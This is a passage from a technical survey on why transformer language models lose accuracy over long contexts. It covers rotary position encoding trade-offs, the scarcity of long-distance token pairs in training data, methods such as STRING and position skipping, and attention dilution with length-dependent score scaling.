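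A larger base is not always better. Oka and colleagues (2026) report in *Frequency Bands in RoPE* that raising the base improves interpolation but worsens extrapolation beyond the training length, and that extrapolation works better when the base equals the training length. Men and colleagues left open whether the base also has an upper limit.

### Why the odds approach one half

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that as the text grows, a rotary head stops reliably favoring nearer positions and stops ranking tokens consistently by relevance. The chance that a far position outscores a near one approaches one half, as does the chance that a key that outscores another at one position scores lower than it at a different position.

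Each key's score is a sum of waves, one per channel, and so is the difference between two keys' scores. If the channels turn at unrelated speeds, then over an enormously long text they pass through every combination of angles about equally often. For each combination, there is another in which every channel is half a turn further on, and the difference has the same size but the opposite sign. This is why the key that scores higher at distance zero scores lower at about half of all distances. A near position likewise outscores a far one only about half the time, because at great enough lengths both scores are random draws from the same collection of values.

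The argument holds only at very great lengths, because every channel must turn many times and Llama 3's slowest channel takes about 2.6 million tokens to turn once. At 100,000 tokens the slow channels have hardly turned and still favour the right key, so the probability of a reversal can be well below one half. The pairing of opposites is also only approximate in some models. In Llama 2, channel 16 turns at exactly a tenth of the speed of channel 0, so some combinations of angles never occur.

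Du and colleagues also prove that a score can stay exactly the same when a key moves to another position or a different token replaces it. These ties depend partly on the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Changing the base doesn't remove the conflict. A larger base slows the channels, which keeps the ranking of tokens stable for longer but makes the scores less sensitive to position. On this account, developers who raise the base to lengthen the context window give up the ability to distinguish positions.

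### A reversal with two channels

Two of Llama 2's channels are enough to produce a reversal. Channel 16 turns 0.1 radian per token and channel 48 turns 0.001. Suppose that a query compares a right and a wrong key at the same distance r, and that their scores are

right: 2 cos(0.001r) + 1.5 cos(0.1r)

wrong: cos(0.001r).

The slow channel favours the right key by one point at distance zero, and the fast channel adds another 1.5 points.

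| Distance r | Right key | Wrong key | Lead of the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 31 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.37 | 0.54 | 1.83 |
| 1,037 | −0.48 | 0.51 | −0.99 |

At a distance of 1,000 tokens, the right key gets 6.3 times the weight of the wrong one. If both keys move back another 37 tokens, the wrong key gets 2.7 times the weight of the right one. The content hasn't changed, and every angle is well within the range that Llama 2 was trained on.

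Reversals also become more common with distance. Near the query, where the slow channel's lead is 1, the fast channel overturns it at about 27 percent of distances. Around 1,000 tokens, the lead has shrunk to 0.54, and the fast channel overturns it at about 38 percent of distances. Past 1,571 tokens, the slow channel itself gives the wrong key the higher score.

Reducing the fast amplitude from 1.5 to 0.5 would keep the right key ahead up to 1,047 tokens, but it would also cut the largest effect of a one-token shift from about 0.15 to 0.05.

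### The share carried by fast channels

Two members of Du's group, Du and Peng, developed this trade-off further with Yuyang Wu. Wu, Du and Peng measure it with the share of a score that fast channels carry,

F = √(sum of A² over fast channels) / √(sum of A² over all channels),

where A is a channel's amplitude. The same definition works for the difference between two keys' scores. In the example above, F is 0.83 for the original lead and 0.45 after the fast amplitude drops to 0.5.

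They prove that the fast part of a score averages nearly zero over the distances in a long text, and that its variance is about half the sum of its squared amplitudes. The fast part therefore acts like noise added to the steadier slow part. More noise causes more reversals, so a head needs a low F to keep its preferences stable.

Sensitivity to position requires the opposite. Suppose that a one-token shift must change the score by at least ζ at some point in the text, measured relative to the overall amplitude. For a text of T tokens, Wu, Du and Peng show that this requires

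F ≥ (ζ − c/T) / R,

where c and R depend on the head's frequencies and on how strictly one defines "fast". The term c/T is the most that the slow channels could supply. It shrinks as the text grows, because only ever slower channels still count as slow, so the fast channels must supply more of the change.

The length limit combines the two requirements: the fraction of reversals must be no more than δ, and the response to a one-token shift must be at least ζ. For a given lead between two keys, there is a length beyond which both requirements cannot be met, provided that the queries and keys stay the same at every length and that a normal distribution predicts the frequency of reversals to within a known error. Even below that length, the requirements are not guaranteed to be met.

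The strict version of the theorem guarantees little at current text lengths. Its formula gives a positive lower bound on reversals only when every channel counts as fast, unless ζ is larger than the fastest channel could supply alone. With Qwen3-8B's frequencies and the constants in the proof, every channel counts as fast only above about 100 million tokens. Wu, Du and Peng describe the bound as deliberately conservative and use a looser criterion in practice. Under that criterion, a channel of this model counts as fast once it completes roughly one turn over the text, so 40 of the 64 channels are fast at 32,768 tokens, but all 64 are fast only at about five million.

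Their measurements are more informative about current models than the limit is. They took queries and keys from the first layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and computed the scores these would produce at every distance up to 32,768 tokens. The largest response to a one-token shift rose closely with F, with rank correlations of 0.975 and 0.988. With cut-offs chosen by the looser criterion, the size of the fluctuations in score differences was also within one percent of the prediction at lengths up to 128K. But these calculations change the distance while keeping the vectors fixed, and in a real long text, earlier layers would alter the vectors too.

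### What the proofs assume about queries and keys

Men and colleagues' rule weights every channel equally because they assume that all coordinates have the same variance. If the variances differ, each cosine in their proof is weighted by the variance in its channel, so a head that relies on slow channels could keep the sum positive with a smaller base than the table requires.

Rotary channels can't all be treated as equal, because their amplitudes can differ greatly within a trained head. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, one slow channel accounts for 92 percent of the total squared amplitude in a sample of 40,960 score differences. This channel rotates only 0.54 radians over 32,768 tokens, so its contribution keeps the same sign if its phase is near zero. There is a separate dispute about what such channels carry.

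Uneven weights can't make every base work, though. At a base of 100, the model had no slow channel. At a base of 10,000, the slowest channel in a head like Llama 2's has a field of 27,205 tokens, so no single channel can favour a match throughout a 32,000-token text. The claim that small bases fail is therefore more convincing than the claim that each length has an exact minimum base.

Du and colleagues hold the query and key fixed and vary the distance, rather than assuming random vectors. But to approximate the scores with a normal distribution, they assume that no channel's amplitude dominates, which is clearly false in Qwen3-8B's first layer. Wu, Du and Peng's results on averages and variances hold for any fixed amplitudes, but their predicted reversal rates still depend on the normal approximation.

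The normal approximation can't become exact for a fixed head, however long the text, because a normal distribution has no largest value and a score can never exceed the sum of its amplitudes. Wu, Du and Peng therefore state the one-half result only conditionally. Pairing opposite angles also gives the result, but only when the frequencies are unrelated.

All the one-half results also assume that every channel rotates. Unrotated channels add a constant to the difference between two keys' scores, and a large enough constant in the right key's favour prevents reversals at any distance. The constant cancels out when the same key is compared at two positions, so unrotated channels can make comparisons of content more stable but don't help determine order.

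### Rounding error

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which adds rounding errors that aren't in the exact formulas. BFloat16, a common 16-bit format for training language models, keeps about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 65,536 and 131,072, the numbers it can represent are 512 apart. A program that stored positions in this format would give hundreds of neighbouring tokens in that range the same position, and the fastest channel's angles would be meaningless.

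Computing the angles in a 32-bit format avoids this error, but rounding the rotated queries and keys to 16 bits still makes the score depend slightly on where the two tokens stand in the text, when it should depend only on the distance between them. *When Precision Meets Position* (2025) reports that BFloat16 makes RoPE deviate from relative encoding in this way, that the error accumulates as texts get longer, and that the first token contributes much of it.

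Rounding can also hide small differences in the scores. BFloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. With amplitudes of 1, Llama 2's eighteen slow channels can change a score by 0.009 for a one-token shift. If a program stored a score of about 10 in BFloat16, rounding would usually erase that change.

In *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, Liu (2026) argues that numerical precision limits how large the base can be. In this analysis, the slowest channel must turn by more than the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent. This caps the base at about 8.4 million for 32-bit numbers. Liu also sets a minimum base, which rises with length and the number of layers. For a million tokens and 96 layers, the minimum is about 32 million, which is above the cap, so by Liu's analysis no base would work.

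Neither the maximum nor the minimum base is convincing as a hard limit. With a base of 100 million, the slowest angle grows by about 10⁻⁸ per token and reaches about 0.01 at position one million. Near 0.01, 32-bit numbers are only about 10⁻⁹ apart, so they can still represent a one-token step. The minimum assumes that losses of alignment multiply from layer to layer, but each layer computes new queries and keys and rotates them afresh. By Liu's criterion, Llama 2 needs a base of over 72,000 at its own training length.

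ALiBi has a more definite problem with numerical precision. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) found that its penalty, which grows with distance, eventually makes attention weights too small for the computer to represent, so they become exactly zero and the head can't attend to those tokens. The researchers confirmed this in pretrained models. In 32-bit arithmetic, a key's weight becomes zero once its score is about 104 points below the highest. If all keys match the query equally well, the head with a slope of 1/2 can't attend beyond about 208 tokens, and the one with a slope of 1/256 can't attend beyond about 26,600.

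### What a rotary transformer can express

In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) ask which patterns a transformer with fixed weights and limited precision can recognise in texts of any length. They represent each task as a rule about strings of symbols, such as "the string starts with a". Without a position encoding, such a transformer can recognise exactly the rules that can be built from logical statements of the form "at some earlier position, this was true".

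If every rotation repeats after a whole number of tokens, the model can also use a position's remainder after division by a fixed number, which lets it tell even positions from odd ones. Ordinary RoPE doesn't have this property because its first channel turns one radian per token, and no whole number of radians makes a complete circle. It instead lets the model look back a fixed number of tokens, for example to the previous one. This works only while the right position scores far enough above the others, and with limited precision it eventually fails to do so.

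Jerad and colleagues then trained transformers on such rules and tested them on longer strings. RoPE with repeating rotations handled rules about even and odd positions at new lengths, but ordinary RoPE did not at any base. They also compared ordinary RoPE with a model without position encoding. On a rule that depends on the immediately preceding symbol, ordinary RoPE stayed perfect up to greater lengths at six of seven bases. It did worse at every base on a rule that requires finding a symbol however far back it is, and on a rule that requires both abilities.

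These results come from small artificial tasks, but they match the trade-off in the two-channel example. Rotation helps a model find the previous token but interferes when the distance to the target shouldn't matter.

### From one head to a whole model

Men and colleagues' minimum base and the limits that Du's and Wu's groups derived all concern one head in one layer. But a transformer has many heads, and one could use slow channels to find the right passage while another uses fast channels to track the order of neighbouring tokens. Later layers could combine their results, much as an induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. The model could then preserve both kinds of information even though no single head does.

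Du and colleagues tested whether multi-head, multi-layer architectures could overcome the limitations and found that they were not enough. This is evidence that depth does not automatically solve the problem, but it doesn't prove that no arrangement of heads can, because an experiment covers only the models and training it includes.

High retrieval scores don't rule out a limit set by rotary encoding itself. A rotary model such as A.X K2 can do well on RULER even if it has lost precise position information at long range, a loss that Du and colleagues predict when developers raise the base.

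The two 2026 papers draw different practical conclusions from similar mathematics. Du and colleagues suggest that long-context models may need fundamentally new ways to encode position. Wu, Du and Peng agree that this may be necessary in the long run, but they think models can still improve considerably with RoPE if each head's reliance on its fast channels is adjusted. They raised accuracy on some tasks this way without retraining, though whether heads should rely on those channels more or less, and by how much, varied with the task.

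## The view that training contains too few long-distance links

Rotary encoding may work well enough at long range, and models may miss distant information because their training data contains too few long-distance links. If so, better data could fix much of the weakness that Men's, Du's and Wu's groups attribute to rotation, without a new encoding.

### How rare long distances are

In a sequence of L tokens, L − r pairs of tokens are exactly r apart. A sequence of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at distance 2,047. Adding up all pairs at distance r or more gives

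(L − r)(L − r + 1)/2,

out of L(L + 1)/2 pairs in total, counting each token's pair with itself. In a long sequence, their share is close to

(1 − r/L)².

In a training sequence of length L, about a quarter of all token pairs are more than L/2 apart, and about 1 percent are more than 0.9L apart. These shares are the same for every L, so training on longer sequences moves the rare distances further out but doesn't eliminate them.

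Short documents make distant pairs even rarer. A document of 10,000 tokens has about 12.5 million pairs at least 5,000 tokens apart, while ten documents of 1,000 tokens have none. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted the pairs in SlimPajama, a widely used training corpus, with its texts cut to at most 2,048 tokens. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20 percent of pairs, and distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5 percent. If every text had been 2,048 tokens long, the shares would have been 25 and 6.25 percent, so short documents made only a modest difference.

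Long-distance links matter much more in a window of 128,000 tokens. In the corpus that Huber and colleagues used, the median document had 466 words and the 99th percentile was 4,955. Developers can pack many documents into one long sequence, but this doesn't supply useful long-distance links. If a mask blocks attention between documents, the model never compares tokens from different documents. Without the mask, it does, but the distant text is unrelated and seldom helps prediction.

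Even in long documents, predicting the next token rarely requires distant information. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took passages of up to 7,000 tokens from reports, meeting transcripts and books, and measured how much of the most recent text a model needed to predict the next token confidently. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough. But they included only tokens that the model predicted correctly with the full text. If models often miss tokens that depend on distant facts, this selection makes such tokens look rarer than they are.

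*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training barely changes attention at rarely seen positions because those positions contribute so little to the updates. This is too simple for a rotary head, which uses the same query and key matrices at every distance, so training on nearby pairs also affects how it scores distant ones. But nearby pairs provide little training in using the rotation of the channels that rotate slowly, because those channels hardly turn over short distances.

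### Reach and exposure

An and colleagues tested whether a model's exposure to a distance in training determines how far back it can find information. They trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each, one in sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other in sequences of 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens of training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and lengthened the text until the model found fewer than two of them.

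The model trained on longer sequences could handle about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training. The other needed about a trillion training tokens to reach the same length. But by the time each model could handle 1,280 tokens, its training data had included about 100 billion pairs of tokens at that distance. The number of pairs at a given distance predicted reach better than the length of the training sequences or the total number of training tokens did.

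This is good evidence that training exposure matters, because the two models had the same architecture and differed in how often each distance appeared in training. But it comes from only two training runs, and neither used sequences longer than 4,096 tokens, so the same relation may not hold at 128,000.

### STRING

If a model handles common distances well and rare ones badly, the software can replace the rare ones when the model runs. An and colleagues' method, STRING (shifted rotary position embedding), does this without any training. It leaves distances below a cut-off S unchanged and replaces every larger distance r with

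r − S + W,

where W is a small constant that keeps the nearest tokens distinct from the shifted ones. An and colleagues set S to L/3 and W to 128. In a model with a 128K window, a key 100K back then gets the rotation for a distance of about 58K, and the model never uses the rarest third of its distances.

The table shows RULER scores at 128K for three models from 2024.

| Model | Needle tests | Variable tracking | Aggregation | Question answering | All 13 tasks |
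|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 70.4 | 36.2 | 58.8 | 77.0 |
| with STRING | 94.0 | 88.1 | 37.6 | 62.7 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.9 | 59.2 | 39.8 | 47.6 | 66.6 |
| with STRING | 92.7 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.0 | 79.0 | 70.3 | 47.2 | 53.7 |
| with STRING | 91.2 | 98.4 | 83.7 | 52.2 | 84.6 |

STRING changes neither the weights nor the number of tokens, so crowding alone can't explain the losses STRING recovers. The larger models could already use the distant text, but the rotations hindered them.

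These gains don't show why the rotations were harmful. In Men and colleagues' analysis, a matching key's average lead shrinks with distance no matter how often that distance occurs in training, so moving keys closer should help even if undertraining isn't the cause. The two pretraining runs are better evidence for undertraining because they compare the same distances after different amounts of exposure in training.

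Avoiding rare distances wasn't enough by itself to raise scores. An and colleagues also used YaRN, Self-Extend and ReRoPE to fit the whole text into the first two-thirds of the trained distances. All three slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on RULER, and YaRN cut the model's variable-tracking score from 70.4 to 39.8. STRING may have done better because, unlike these methods, it keeps the original one-token steps among distant keys.

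STRING also puts distant tokens out of order. It gives a key 43K tokens back a smaller distance than a key 10K back, and it can give two keys about 42K tokens apart the same distance. RULER's tasks rarely depend on the order of events that far apart, so this would hardly show in the scores.

### How data selects frequencies

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie offer an account of what a head learns when most useful information is nearby. They describe the training data with a dependency profile K(r), which measures how much a prediction depends on information r tokens back. They scale the profile to sum to one, and define its width W as the largest distance at which it is above zero. A channel's usefulness is its positional contrast averaged over the profile:

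U(ω) = Σ K(r) · (1 − cos(ωr)).

The derivative of U with respect to ω explains their rule that the best frequency is π/W, the highest that keeps all these distances in order. It is

Σ K(r) · r · sin(ωr).

When ωW is at most π, every angle ωr lies between 0 and π, where the sine is never negative, so U keeps rising until ω reaches π/W.

The exact constant depends on the requirement to keep distances in order. If all distances up to W matter equally, the average contrast is 1 − sin(ωW)/(ωW), which is 1 at ω = π/W and peaks at about 1.22 when ω is about 4.5/W. Without the requirement, the best frequency would be about 40 percent higher, but it would still fall as W grew.

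To test the prediction, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie generated sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks of 32 to 2,048. Each block had a hidden value of +1 or −1, and each number in it was that value plus random noise. They trained a small two-layer attention network to output the number 16 places back. They averaged the frequencies its second layer used on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to channels with larger amplitudes. Longer blocks led to lower frequencies. The best fit was 3.02 divided by the block length, compared with the predicted π (about 3.14) divided by the block length.

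The match is close but hard to interpret. The answer was always 16 places back, so a profile that describes only where the answer is would have kept the same width throughout. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie instead measured the profile by how strongly numbers at each distance correlate, which depends on block length. Training lasted only 200 steps, so the network may have learned to average over a block instead of picking out one number.

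In a more realistic test, they trained 12-layer language models on synthetic school mathematics problems. Problems with more steps have wider dependencies, and the models trained on them used lower frequencies. This supports the claim that data influences which channels a model uses.

However, a long-distance link doesn't necessarily train the slow channels. When a model looks up a key in a long list and returns the value beside it, it uses position only to link the key to its neighbour, as an induction head does. According to Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie's analysis, the relevant width is then about one token, regardless of the list's length.

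### Long documents with real links

The most direct remedy is to train on long documents in which later passages depend on earlier ones. In *Which Long Documents Matter?*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Tencent compared several ways of choosing such documents. They extended Qwen2.5-3B's context to 128K tokens, training each version on 6 billion tokens, and raised the rotary base to 200 million, far above Men and colleagues' minimum for that length.

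At 128K, training on a random sample of naturally long documents scored about 3.3 points higher on RULER than training on sequences packed from a general collection. At 8K, the difference was small. Jia and colleagues then kept only documents in which more than 5 percent of tokens were "key" tokens, which a model predicts much better with distant text than without it.

This selection raised the average RULER score from 78.0 to 81.3. On the recall tasks in HELMET, another long-context benchmark, the score at 128K rose from 62.8 to 83.5. Choosing documents by general quality did not beat random selection. *LADM* (2025), which selects documents by the attention between their passages, also reports better long-context performance in experiments at 32K.

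Jia and colleagues compared random documents with documents selected for long-distance links. Both sets filled the 128K window, so each distance occurred equally often, and the improvement must have come from the text itself. Counting the pairs at each distance therefore misses part of the problem. But the selected documents did not consistently improve aggregation or variable tracking, and at 128K both were slightly worse.

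### Changing the position numbers

Long documents with useful links are scarce, but a developer can make short links look long by changing the position numbers. If a sentence depends on another one 50 tokens earlier and the numbering skips ahead by 30,000 between them, the model trains on the same link at a distance of 30,050. The 2023 method PoSE (positional skip-wise training) uses such jumps at random places, and Mehta and colleagues' randomised version of YaRN relies on a similar idea.

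*Shuffle the Context* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added a second step called self-distillation. The model processes each text twice, once with ordinary numbering and once with altered numbering, and training penalises differences between the two predictions. The altered numbering either contains a jump or is rotated so that the start of the text gets the last position numbers. Li and colleagues tested the methods while extending Llama 3 8B to 64K and Qwen3-4B to 256K, and obtained the following RULER results.

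| Training method | Llama, all tasks at 64K | Llama, one needle among similar ones | Llama, variable tracking | Qwen, all tasks at 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary numbering | 57.3 | 31.0 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| PoSE | 67.5 | 70.6 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Self-distillation with a jump | 69.3 | 82.6 | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| Self-distillation with rotated numbering | 71.3 | 88.4 | 67.1 | 67.9 |

The extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. Running the model twice with other kinds of random noise, such as noise in the attention scores, added less than two points in a shorter run, while altered positions added 11. Training the ordinary model for longer helped little. But the gains for Qwen were small, and every method made Llama worse at variable tracking. A model that learns to ignore changes in distance may find facts more reliably but lose some of the information about order that it needs to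 connect them.

Random positions can also help models trained from scratch. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, drew random fractional positions from a fixed range in training and spaced them evenly at test time. With sinusoidal encoding, their model copied about 80 percent of strings correctly at twice the training length. A model without position encoding copied about 20 percent correctly at 1.5 times that length. These models were small, and accuracy still fell as the strings got longer.

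### Learning positions from another model

Distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Huber and colleagues used it, with Llama 4 Scout as the teacher, to teach long-range retrieval with short documents. In the 128K stage of the student's training, they packed many short documents into each sequence and masked attention between them. At all three settings of the rotary base, the student did better on needle tests and RULER than a model that learned only from the actual next tokens of the same texts.

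Huber and colleagues suggest that the teacher's probabilities vary slightly with position and so give the student information about position. They call their evidence correlational, and their proposed mechanism is incomplete because rotary scores depend only on the distance between tokens. If the teacher used the same mask, moving a whole document within the window should change its predictions only through rounding error or some other part of the model that depends on absolute position. The student may simply have benefited from a richer training signal.

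*Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (Dai, Quan and Taha, 2026) combines distillation with jumps in position numbering. The student is an indexer, a small module that picks the tokens the main model should attend to, so that the model can skip the rest. In one test, an indexer trained on 8K sequences with ordinary numbering selected only 13 percent of the most-attended tokens at 16K. Dai and colleagues then added jumps and gave the teacher the same altered positions, so that the indexer could learn from the teacher's attention at long distances.

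On two of three models, the new indexer raised perplexity at lengths up to 32K by an amount within about half a percentage point of the increase from an indexer trained on 32K sequences. On one of these models, training it took about a third as much compute per token. Short texts can therefore be enough to teach attention over long distances, at least when the teacher model already has that ability.

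### Failures that more practice may not fix

The rarity of long-distance links in training probably explains only part of the problem. If it explained everything, accuracy should fall steadily as a fact gets further from the question. An and colleagues found roughly this pattern in 13 open models, which failed most often on facts in the first third of the text. But GPT-3.5-Turbo did best with answers at the very start, and Qwen3-4B still had a dip in accuracy for facts in the middle of the text after Li and colleagues' ordinary long-context training.

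The tasks a model is trained on can also produce such a dip. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with Liu and colleagues' paper, trained models from scratch on memory tasks. Models trained to recall a whole list favoured its beginning, those trained to recall recent items favoured the end, and those trained on both showed a U shape. In *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), fine-tuning with answers only in late positions strengthened the bias towards the end, while fine-tuning on contexts whose order carried no information improved performance in the middle without hurting it at the start. The position of useful information in training therefore matters, as well as how often each distance occurs. But training can't be the only cause of the U shape, because *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found it in untrained networks.

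Some losses occur even when the relevant text is close to the question. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant text to short problems. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite the evidence word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them was 24 percent lower than without the added text. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount when the evidence came right before the question. The relevant tokens were then as close together as in the short version, so a lack of long-distance links in training can't explain that loss.

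They also masked all the irrelevant text, leaving only the evidence, a long gap and the question, and accuracy still fell. Unfamiliar distances could have contributed, but in a full 128K sequence, pairs of tokens 30,000 apart are about three-quarters as common as neighbouring pairs. The gap itself may have been less familiar than the distance, since ordinary training text contains no long masked stretches.

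## The view that crowding and the causal mask are to blame

Even a perfect position encoding would not prevent every loss at long range. Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so each extra token leaves less for the others. The causal mask also gives the first tokens of a text more routes to the answer than later tokens, regardless of the position encoding. The NoLiMa results fit this kind of explanation, because accuracy fell in longer texts even when the needle was as close to the end as in shorter ones.

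### The arithmetic of dilution

If a head gives the right key a score of g and its n − 1 competitors a score of 0, the right key's weight is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

If one token's attention score is 10 points above the others, which all score the same, its attention weight is 0.96 among 1,000 tokens, 0.18 among 100,000 and 0.02 among a million. This loss, called dilution, would be the same under any position encoding.

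Solving for the lead that keeps the weight at some value w gives

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(w/(1 − w)).

When the relevant token gets half the attention weight, the second term is zero, and the required lead in score is 6.9 points among 1,000 tokens, 11.5 among 100,000 and 13.8 among a million. Each doubling of the text's length adds about 0.69 points.

The required lead grows slowly with the number of tokens, and a lead of 20 points would keep half the weight on one token among 485 million. But training on short texts does little to push heads toward a lead that large. Among 4,096 tokens, a lead of 13 points already gives a token 99 percent of the weight, and a larger lead could add only the remaining 1 percent. Among a million tokens, the same 13-point lead gives it 31 percent. Dilution is therefore also partly a training problem, since longer training texts would encourage larger leads.

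Real competitors don't tie, and the few that come close do most of the damage. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove that if m distractors score within Δ points of the right key, its weight is at most

1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)).

If 200 distractors score within three points of the target token, the target's attention weight can't exceed about 0.09, however low the other tokens score. A distractor three points behind the target gets as much weight as about 1,100 tokens that are ten points behind. Kamradt's sandwich sentence had almost no near matches among the essays, so an attention head could find it in a very long text. It would be much harder to find one entry in a log with thousands of similar ones.

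### Bugs, bank logs and better queries

Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks of this harder kind. The first was to find a one-line bug in 5 to 10,000 lines of code, and the second was to find the single faulty entry in a bank log of 25 to 500 transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the text grew. Reasoning before answering helped with short texts but made little difference with the longest.

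The extra lines were realistic distractors, which are necessary for dilution. But adding code on both sides of the bug also moved the bug further from the question, so the test doesn't separate the effects of crowding and distance.

Bansal and colleagues argue that reasoning can't fix dilution, because the attention weight a new token places on the right key limits how much it can draw from that key. This bound is correct for a single attention layer, but each new token has its own query, which may match the key far better than the question's query did. The limit they saw in small models is not general, since DeepSeek V4-Pro's MRCR score at a million tokens nearly doubled when it reasoned first.

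They propose to improve the queries directly through test-time training, which adjusts some of a model's weights on the input before the model answers. Their method processes the text once and stores all the keys and values. It then runs 32 training steps, each of which picks a random span of 128 tokens, measures how well the model predicts it, and changes only the matrices that produce queries. The stored keys stay valid, so the model doesn't have to process the whole text again. The procedure uses about as much computation as writing 8,192 tokens of reasoning.

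If the training loss were the negative logarithm of the correct key's attention weight, each training step would move the query towards that key and away from the attention-weighted average of all keys. This would help most when attention is widely spread. In practice, Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.6 points on LongBench-v2 and 14.1 on ZeroScrolls, two collections of long-text tasks. Its score on questions about long dialogues rose from 30.8 to 43.6. Summarisation improved less, by about as much as it did with ordinary reasoning.

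The actual loss is unrelated to the question because the spans are random. *EASE-TTT* (2026) makes this criticism, and *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) trains instead on spans that the model itself marks as relevant. In an example from that paper, attention grew stronger around the chosen span, mainly in the middle layers. These gains show that heads can extract more from the same keys, but not that crowding was the original problem, since better queries would also help if rotation had weakened the match.

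### Scaling scores with length

If the lead has to grow with ln n, software can multiply every score by a factor that grows the same way. Let the right key score 1 and all the others ρ, and let the factor be γ ln n. Since e^(γ ln n) = n^γ, the right key's weight becomes

n^γ / (n^γ + (n − 1)·n^(γρ)).

The two terms in the denominator balance when γ = 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5, this critical value is 2.

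| γ | Weight among 1,000 tokens | Among 100,000 | Among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analysed how this affects a whole layer. In their simplified layer, the queries, keys and values are all the token's own normalised vector, so every token's best match is itself. Below the critical γ, attention spreads evenly and all outputs converge on one direction, unless the layer also adds back its input. The gradients through the attention step also vanish, so such a layer would be hard to train at that length. Above the critical γ, each token attends only to itself and the layer passes its input on unchanged. When similarities between tokens vary, there can be an intermediate range of γ in which each token attends to a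 small group of others.

The analysis supports existing practice. Some Qwen models and two published methods, SSMax and SWAN-GPT, scale attention scores by ln n. YaRN scales both the query and the key, so its factor on the scores grows with the square of the logarithm. But in a trained head, the best match is usually a token other than the query's own, so a factor above the critical value can still be useful. Such a factor makes the head select only its best match, which suits looking up a name but not averaging over a paragraph.

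Logarithmic growth depends on the assumption that the gaps between scores stay the same as the text grows. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and draw the keys at random from a sphere. With more keys, the nearest competitors come closer to the best match, and the factor has to grow like n^(2/(d − 1)), where d is the number of dimensions that the keys effectively fill. Between 1,000 and a million tokens, the factor grows by about 12 percent if the keys fill 128 dimensions, but becomes 32 times as large if they fill only five. Logarithmic scaling would double it over the same range. If the scores are instead normally distributed, the factor needs to grow only like √(ln n), which makes it 1.4 times as large. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the right scaling depends on how the competing scores are spread. That spread differs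 between heads, so a single factor for a whole model is a compromise.

### Models without position encoding also break

Rotation does not explain the whole problem, because a NoPE model, which has no rotation, also fails beyond a certain length. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, trained one with 1.1 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, in sequences of 2,048. It matched a similar RoPE model on short reasoning tests. Past the training length, it kept working slightly longer than the RoPE model, to about 2,400 tokens, before its performance collapsed too. The spread of its attention, measured by entropy, began to rise at the same point as its perplexity.

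They then multiplied all the scores by a constant. The table gives perplexity on books.

| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 14.5 | 491 | 489 | 600 |
| RoPE with YaRN, no fine-tuning | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 327 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 514 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 45.3 | 224 |
| NoPE, scores × 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 199 |
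| NoPE, a factor for each head, tuned at 8K | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 722 |

A single scaling factor recovers nearly all of the performance lost at 4K. It recovers less at greater lengths, and the larger factors harm performance on short texts. Tuning a separate factor for each of the 704 heads works better. Within a layer, heads with more concentrated attention needed larger factors, which fits Bruno and colleagues' view that no single scaling factor suits every head.

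However, dilution alone can't explain such a sudden collapse. Doubling the text length reduces a head's lead by only 0.69 points, yet perplexity rose more than twentyfold. Wang and colleagues also estimate that the model needs about 1.2 times the usual scale at twice the training length, 1.5 at four times and 1.8 at eight times, which is more than the 1.09, 1.18 and 1.27 that scaling by ln n would give. A NoPE model gets information about order only from the causal mask, and unfamiliar lengths may disrupt that information too.

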